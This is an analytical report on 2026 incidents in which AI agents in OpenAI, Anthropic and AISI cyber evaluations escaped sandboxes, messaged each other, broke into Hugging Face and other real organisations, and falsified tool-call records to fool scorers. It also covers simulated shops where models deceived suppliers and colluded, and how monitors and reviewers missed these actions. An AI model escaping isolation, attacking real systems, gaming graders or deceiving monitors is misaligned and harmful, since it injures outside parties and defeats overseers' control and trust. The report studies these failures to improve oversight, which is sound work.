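The intrusion began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards on its customer models, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents bypassed their isolation, exchanged messages with one another and reached the internet, where they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

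The technical report that OpenAI published in August makes it possible to set each signal beside the response:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the July incident do not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
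| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service | OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and closes the known weakness |
| 7 July | No new signal | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, without setting off an alert that OpenAI reports | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
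| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to understand, because the responders had largely worked out what was happening. They knew that agents in an evaluation were using an internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff then let the run continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so hostile activity nearby looks like part of the test. To judge an alert about scanning during such a test, responders need to know which machines the agent is allowed to scan, and the alert does not include that information.

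The responders also seem to have missed a worse intrusion, in which agents had gained administrator access to the same service the evening before. OpenAI discovered this nine days later, and only because the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working.

On 5 July OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and reported it to the software's maker. These repairs were sensible but did not address the agents' readiness to look for another way out. Knight Capital's repair after its 2011 loss was similarly narrow.

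The leaders of the response were apparently unaware of the message board, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier and a separate team had seen it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on contributed to the incident. The company does not say whom the team told in May.

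The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, but agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later.

### Where the time went

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission, 26 May | The alert of 19 July | 54 days |
| The alert of 27 June | The alert of 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents gain administrator access to an internal service, 26 June | OpenAI opens an incident, 5 July | 9 days |
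| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face, 11 July | The alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| The alert of 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

How quickly OpenAI detected the problem depends on who counts as able to respond. If the team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May could have had the run stopped, OpenAI detected the problem almost immediately and then took nearly eight weeks to contain it. If only the security responders count, detection took 32 days, until 27 June. Either way, people at OpenAI knew that agents were misusing its systems at least two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

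Nobody at OpenAI was in a position to see the break-in itself. The company had chain-of-thought monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's written reasoning, on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had none on these evaluations. It had also removed the safeguards that restrain a model, and a monitor might have made up for their absence. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

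The delay of five and a half hours on 19 July was much shorter than the others, but the agents were working fast. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they were reading the first of 956 stored secrets, which included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. By the time responders began stopping the runs, the agents had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI now expects runs to be stopped within half an hour of its most severe alerts, unless staff can show that the alert is a false alarm. If someone had done that on 19 July, the agents would not have obtained the secrets or control of the cluster.

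On 23 July OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but six days later they found another version still running. Unlike Cruise, OpenAI tried to stop every copy, but it didn't find the last one until ten days after the alert, which suggests that it had no complete list of where the models were running. It has since begun building a tool that can halt evaluations by type across the company.

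OpenAI's failure to stop the behaviour in May might also have made the research model more likely to repeat it in July. The model was still in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that the model probed outside its task more often as training went on, in some cases because it had been rewarded for doing so. OpenAI considers this a likely contributor to the July behaviour but has not tested what the model would have done without those weeks.

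### What outsiders could add

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

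Their account makes the restart of 7 July look bolder than OpenAI's does. OpenAI approved the restart two days after opening a security incident, and its researchers launched several large experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. OpenAI could have tested the repair with little effort by first running a hundred agents and having a person read their traces. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so anyone counting the messages between them would easily have noticed the traffic.

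At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents in the attack stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that an unexpected outside process killed them than that they ran out of budget, because so many stopped together and the researchers had seen no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out at once. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face, the victim, therefore did more to contain the intrusion than OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. A smaller victim might not have noticed the intrusion.

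No agent tried to warn a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it, although many agents said that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Some of those that considered warning someone saw no way to do it. A company could give its agents a simple way to report problems to a human, but judging from these transcripts, it seems unlikely that many would use it.

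Agents tried to falsify the record of their own tool calls to fool the test's automated scorer. The two accounts of whether this affected the logs are hard to reconcile, which matters for offline review. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may not have counted small tests, and all the known falsifications were small tests. The steps that prepared each falsification also remained visible in the transcript. Even so, a company that relies on traces should keep at least one record that the agent cannot reach.

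The volume of material also limited the outside researchers. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They caught the model making errors and expect that others remain.

Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and investigation from their review, so they could not examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or what the people who approved the restart knew. The public so far has only OpenAI's summary of the messages in which staff discussed these decisions. An official inquiry could have demanded the messages themselves, as Quinn Emanuel obtained Cruise's.

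### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and four of the six runs targeted the same one. The earliest incident happened in April, between 85 and 114 days before Anthropic identified it on 24 July.

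In the four related runs, Claude was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run it published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed and ran in the hour or so before the public registry's automatic defences removed it. Anthropic was unaware of the package at the time. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

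Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after it had identified the incidents. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. The delay may have mattered, since stolen credentials can stay usable until their owner replaces them. Anthropic had not yet reached one of the three organisations when it went public. The other two had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, so a laboratory that relied on victims to complain would not have learned of those two intrusions.

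Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for its first search, but the agent overlooked a set of them. In August, while gathering material for a separate investigation by METR, staff came across the missing set and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for six to eight months. Anthropic's September assessment puts the total at seven runs and four models.

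Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cyber security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that there were few other intrusions of this kind. However, the first pass would have missed harm that left no trace of internet access, and Claude belongs to the same family of models as the agents it was reviewing.

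The result also does not rule out less serious cases. In October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including a false tip to the police that went undiscovered for two months. A search for intrusions could easily miss a false tip, because it doesn't involve breaking into anything.

### An internet connection that nobody knew about

Irregular, an outside partner of Anthropic, supplied the tests and helped run them. Claude's task in each was to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve hidden text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company realized this until Anthropic's review.

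Anthropic says checking every internet connection before the tests began, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first would surely have taken less effort. A test that is meant to be offline should produce no internet traffic, so even a crude alarm could have caught the first connection. There was no equally simple rule for detecting most of the failures described so far, such as the retailer's refunds.

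A live monitor would also have had plenty of time to act, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A person checking every two hours could have interrupted any of them, though perhaps not before the damage began.

Anthropic relied mostly on reviewing a sample of runs, which is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. The six runs made up about one in 23,500 of those that Anthropic first examined. A company that reviewed one run in twenty and recognised every intrusion it read would have a 30% chance of picking at least one of the seven bad runs, and a 5% chance of catching any incident that consisted of a single run. Reviewing one run in ten would raise the first figure to 52%. A company could do far better by searching every run for one telling sign, such as an outside web address, and then reading the matches closely, which is roughly what Anthropic did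 afterwards.

The agents were an unreliable last line of defence. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Anthropic reports that in the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Agents should have a way to abort their tasks, and a failed attempt to abort would be a good trigger for an alert.

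ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the intended target. An agent stuck on a task that nobody has completed is therefore a good candidate for closer monitoring, and companies can identify such tasks before a run begins.

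In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, largely because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that Claude was biased towards that belief and had acted recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic reported greater damage in September as well, saying that Claude had deleted records belonging to the company with the shared name. A postmortem written within a week is useful to other laboratories that need to check their own systems, but readers should treat its explanation of causes as provisional.

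### Three days at a government institute

The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

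The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes on his software blog, dates the activity to 25–28 July. The agents therefore worked for up to three days before anyone noticed. Their attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. According to Out-Law News, a legal news service, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they were forbidden to do with it. It had also switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models. When it spotted the problem, it ended the tests and isolated the affected systems. Later that day it disabled the models for all its users and briefed the authorities.

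| Incident | How long it went unnoticed | What revealed it | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | About 8 days | An alert on OpenAI's own systems, then a comparison of notes with Hugging Face | Most agents stopped for an unknown reason; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | The runs finished, without anyone intervening |
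| Anthropic's fourth incident | 6 to 8 months | Staff gathering transcripts for METR | The run finished, without anyone intervening |
| AISI's evaluation | Up to 3 days | Its security team noticed unusual data transfers | AISI stopped the tests |

Every alert raised while agents were still running came from ordinary security monitoring of networks, accounts and data transfers. None came from a system that read the agents' reasoning, because no such system was watching these evaluations in real time. Ordinary monitoring would miss the retailer's refunds, but it can detect an agent that breaks into things, since human and software intruders disturb a network in much the same way. It was poor at showing what had caused the disturbance. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders needed another day to learn that their agents had been inside Hugging Face.

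### Whether rivalry was a cause

Neither company names competition as a cause. OpenAI points to its models' behaviour, gaps in its safeguards and how staff handled early signs. Anthropic blames operational security and the two failings in its models. Their silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because a company has reasons not to admit cutting corners. But blaming competition would spread the responsibility and strengthen the case for rules that bind everyone, so a company that wanted such rules might have been expected to mention it.

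The passage that comes closest concerns training. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. It suspects that flawed environments, especially those that reward cheating, contributed to the intrusions. Competition would produce this kind of haste, but a laboratory without rivals might also want as many environments as it could get, because they make its models better. The link between flawed environments and the intrusions is also uncertain. The September assessment found no single root cause for Claude's biased reasoning, and the mild forms of it that appeared in training did not become more common as training went on.

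Anthropic was also slowing some of its work during the months when the intrusions went unnoticed. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and its reviewers flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults. That same month it began a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. Researchers also temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security.

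This was a lot of effort, which counts against the idea that Anthropic could not spare any. The earliest of the six runs took place in the month the effort began, but nobody noticed it because the effort did not properly cover evaluations, least of all those built by outside partners. Anthropic had underestimated the danger of a test in which everything was supposed to be fictional, and it seems to have relied on its partner's settings without checking them. Ignorance and unclear responsibility explain this better than a race does. In the two-firm example, rivalry changed a firm's decision only when monitoring was worth its price but not the delay it caused. Checking whether a sandbox is connected to the internet costs little and causes almost no delay, so a company that understood the risk would have done it even in a race.

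Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure also suggests that it had missed its own intrusions because it did not know what to look for. It began searching two days after learning of OpenAI's accident, before any law had changed, though it may also have feared for its reputation if someone else found the intrusions first. AISI gives another reason to doubt that rivalry explains such failures, since it sells no models and still ran agents on the internet without a monitor that could stop them. But one public body is weak evidence, and a laboratory's release date could also put pressure on an institute that tests its models.

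The role of competitive pressure is less clear in OpenAI's case. Stopping the run on 27 June would not have delayed the launch of the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never planned to launch it. Stopping the run might have slowed research that OpenAI hoped to use in later products. The quick, large restart in July suggests that people were in a hurry, but the company's account doesn't show whether they were worried about a competitor, an internal deadline or a queue of waiting experiments.

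Both companies delayed some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and it acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and kept its higher-risk training environments out of use for several weeks. Neither company says it waited for the other to pause, so competition had not made pausing impossible. But the pauses followed public embarrassment, which makes a second failure more damaging. Uber, too, brought back the second operator only after a death. The pauses are therefore poor evidence of how either company weighed speed against monitoring before the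 incidents.

Anthropic's call for coordinated pacing is better evidence that its managers feel competitive pressure. The company distinguishes the caution it can exercise alone from industry-wide measures to prevent what it calls "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". It wants a lawful, verifiable mechanism for the industry-wide measures, and some of its senior leaders signed a letter asking for greater coordination. A company that expected to lose nothing by slowing down alone would have less need for such coordination. However, the call concerns the general speed of AI development, and Anthropic does not connect it to the unmonitored evaluations.

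In August OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals, and it had not published its on-call staff's reasoning on 27 June. That reasoning would be better evidence of the cause than either company's general statements. If the staff let the run continue to avoid delaying research, that would support an explanation based on haste, and possibly on rivalry. If they thought the agents' behaviour was a normal part of a hacking test, better instructions might have been enough.

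## Controlled tests of unattended agents and of monitors

The laboratories' postmortems describe only a few runs that went wrong, so they cannot show how often another agent would do the same or how well a monitor would handle the next incident. In a controlled test, researchers can repeat a task many times, change one condition and count the failures. These tests are less realistic, however, because a simulated company has no real customers to harm and the agent may recognize the simulation.

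### Shops run by agents

*Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers newer models with better tools and vending machines in three cities. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. The agent still showed poor judgement in unusual situations. It was ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire an employee as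 a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

People still oversaw these shops to some extent. Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase, and employees stepped in when a deal went wrong. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the agent in their newsroom instead manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

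The visit in that title was to a real shop in San Francisco. Its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. By September 2026 the shop was losing money fast. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so one failing shop is poor evidence about agents in general.

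Tests run in simulation are easy to repeat. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of about $15,500 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 averaged about $11,200. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models, with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

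Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers by inventing price histories, GPT-6 Sol by keeping goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 by concealing duplicate shipments. The three models did not collude with one another when they competed at the same location, but some earlier models had. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a July contest, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

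Andon Labs tells the models that it will judge them solely on their final balance, so these tests probably overstate how often an agent with ordinary instructions would cheat. But they also show that monitoring only results can miss misconduct. Opus 5 finished the July contest with the most money, so an owner who watched only the bank balance would have considered it the best of the three. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* notes, however, that it ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

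### Long runs and unnoticed errors

Agents would need less monitoring if they noticed their own mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested this with six models on computer tasks of more than 60 steps across several applications. Each agent took over one of its own runs after the run had gone wrong, with no hint that anything was wrong. Depending on the model, the agents noticed the problem in 20% to 38% of cases, after an average delay of 9 to 42 steps. Most of the errors were bad decisions, which produce no error message, rather than slips such as clicking the wrong button. The retailer's agent made this kind of error when it misread the courier's dates. Its run took only six tool calls, so it would probably have finished before noticing.

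In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, agents sometimes noticed a fault but didn't change their plan, and submitted work with errors they had already seen.

Long runs vary widely in length. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studies how one early error spreads through later steps, using tasks that averaged between 10 and 33 steps. One of the Claude runs that broke into a real company's systems took more than 2,000 actions. Failure rates from the shorter tasks may therefore not predict how often overnight runs fail.

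Some failures appear only after days of normal work. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of past events to agents that have a continuing job, such as writing a daily digest. One agent, a Claude Haiku model that could choose when to sleep, worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. A five-day trial would have given it a perfect score, but a simple alarm for a missing digest would have caught the problem on the eighth day.

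An agent can also stay busy without making progress. GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but it spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion set it back, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. A monitor that counted its actions would not have flagged a problem, so an operator also needs a measure of progress.

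*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to those of an office. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and lasting memory, and some tried to mislead them. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, took destructive actions and in several cases reported success when the task had failed. The study presents eleven selected cases, so it gives no failure rate. It also found that most seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person, who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. Demonstrations of agents working alone for days may involve similar unreported help.

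### Rerunning the July scenario

The worst intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in July involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package during a hacking exercise. To find out how often models behave like this, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into someone else's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Claude Opus 5 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 33%.

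In a separate test, Anthropic gave the models software and data tasks that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The table shows the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to cross the boundary in the sandbox test.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
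|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Assuming 150 runs per model, the rates of about a third have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are indistinguishable in the hacking exercise. Both did much better than Mythos 5, but neither did better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. A low score is not very reassuring, because Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. The two tests also rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it caused severe harm in about a third of the hacking runs.

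The percentages do not apply to ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and few customers give an agent an impossible hacking task. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. But Mythos 5 had expressed the same belief during the real incident, so Anthropic cannot dismiss the simulated harm on those grounds.

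Instructions can greatly change how agents behave. Anthropic replayed the point at which Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website, and the model acted against the site in about 69% of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site prohibiting access cut the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software its customers use reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A clear statement of what an agent may access or change is therefore worth writing, although Replit's agent deleted data despite having such instructions.

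The British AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar simulations on GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of the simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models did so less often, so newer models are evidently not always safer. The 29.2% is not comparable with Anthropic's figures because the scenarios and the definition of harm differ.

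Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the July incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Researchers can now add that case, but they still have to think of other cases to test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds case studies of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These show that such failures are possible but do not estimate how common they are.

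Differences in test results can also be too small to act on. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra practice at respecting boundaries. The version without the extra practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it because it expected customers to agree. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the extra practice. This is a clearer case of commercial considerations affecting safety than anything in the companies' accounts of their monitoring, although Anthropic mentions customers' preferences rather than a rival.

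### Whether people notice

Psychologists have studied how well people watch machines since the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols were missing signals. In a study published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. Although the task stayed the same, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

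Automation complacency, which Uber failed to guard against, comes from a machine's reliability rather than from watching it for a long time. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did two flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored a set of gauges. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. Someone who answers email while an agent works is therefore more likely to miss its failures than someone who only watches it, and the risk may grow as the agent improves.

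People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

The exact percentages will not apply to people who supervise agents. A double step of a pointer is unmistakable once seen, but a reviewer may read a harmful command and think it reasonable, as Grigorev did. However, supervisors of agents can pause the work, which a radar operator could not.

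Recent data on agents, such as the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, describe people's habits better than their accuracy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

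That may be a sensible use of limited attention, since hardly anyone can read hundreds of prompts carefully. But people often interrupt to supply missing information, so a higher interruption rate does not prove that they catch more harm. Users who had bad experiences may also have given up on the agent, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group. A company could measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting a few fake dangerous requests among the real ones. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of fictional weapons to the scans.

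### A million actions, ten of them harmful

An automated monitor does not get bored, but it can bury its human reviewers in false alarms. Its recall is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The usefulness of its alerts also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful actions are in the first place. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

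*b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)*

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate reads a million actions, ten of which are harmful. It flags nine of the harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is correct. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 500 hours. The table compares this monitor with three others that read the same actions.

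| Recall | False alarm rate | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 5.5 hours |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 5.3 hours |

Perfect recall would catch only one more harmful action and save no review time. A team with 20 hours for review would do much better with the last monitor than with the first, even though the last monitor misses half of the harmful actions. In that time, the team could read all of the last monitor's alerts and find five harmful actions. It could read only about 400 of the first monitor's alerts, which would include 0.4 harmful actions on average.

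Intrusions were far rarer in Anthropic's search of old transcripts. Of the 9.2 million transcripts that its first pass flagged, seven were from runs with intrusions, or about one in 1.3 million.

A second monitor can reduce the number of alerts that people must review. If it rereads the 10,009 alerts from the first monitor in the table, keeps 90% of the correct ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, reviewers will receive about eight correct alerts and 100 false ones. But this works only if the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic appointed a second agent as chief executive of its office shop to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. The chief executive granted requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic observes that the two agents had many of the same blind spots because they had the same underlying model.

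### Replaying the 2026 incidents

A laboratory can test a monitor on a past incident by running it on the old transcripts and seeing what it flags. OpenAI made a claim of this kind when it said that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The statement does not include a false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many other pages the team would have received that week. A page might not have stopped the run either, since staff let it continue after the alert of 27 June.

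Anthropic replayed the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new blocking monitors, built to detect attempts to leave a sandbox, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber safeguards on its customer models would also have blocked all three. But they react to the description of the exercise, before the agent has done anything wrong, so they would block legitimate hacking tests too.

Two more general monitors did less well. The automated approval mode in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A 7% denial rate is almost useless for blocking actions, but it could be valuable for raising an alarm, because if each denial were independent, there would be a 97% chance of at least one in 50 actions. But Claude Code asks the user to step in only after three denials in a row, and at that rate the chance that any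 given three actions would all be denied is about one in 2,900. Counting denials over a whole run would be a better trigger for this kind of case.

The other was an offline monitor, which Anthropic uses mainly to look for sabotage. It would have caught the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the research model but probably missed the one with Mythos 5, where it flagged only about 1% of actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

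Including the reasoning made detection worse for Mythos 5, which complicates OpenAI's argument that reading a model's reasoning is much more effective than watching its actions alone. However, the monitor probably caught the research model's incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, but this would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms.

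All these replays benefit from hindsight, because the people who design a monitor after an incident know what the agent did, which records matter and roughly when the trouble began. If PocketOS wrote a rule against deleting storage volumes at Railway, the rule would catch the April deletion on every replay, but it might miss an agent that emptied the database without deleting the volume. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it find more of this type of behaviour when it reviewed old transcripts, and its current monitor may have benefited from it too.

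Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Its monitors built to detect sandbox escapes caught every incident, while each of its two general monitors missed one of the three incidents. That is too few incidents to measure recall. At 95% confidence, a monitor that catches two of three could have a true recall between about 9% and 99%.

A fairer test would finalize the monitor's design first, then give it incidents its designers had never seen, mixed with a realistic number of harmless runs. OpenAI and Anthropic could run such tests by exchanging transcripts with confidential details removed. Each would learn how its monitors handle the other company's failures and how many false alarms they raise.

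### Few tests in live use

Customers who buy a monitoring product have even less evidence to judge it by. A November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Of the 45 sources without a formal evaluation, 42 were grey literature, such as vendors' websites. Eight of the nine live evaluations appeared in academic publications.

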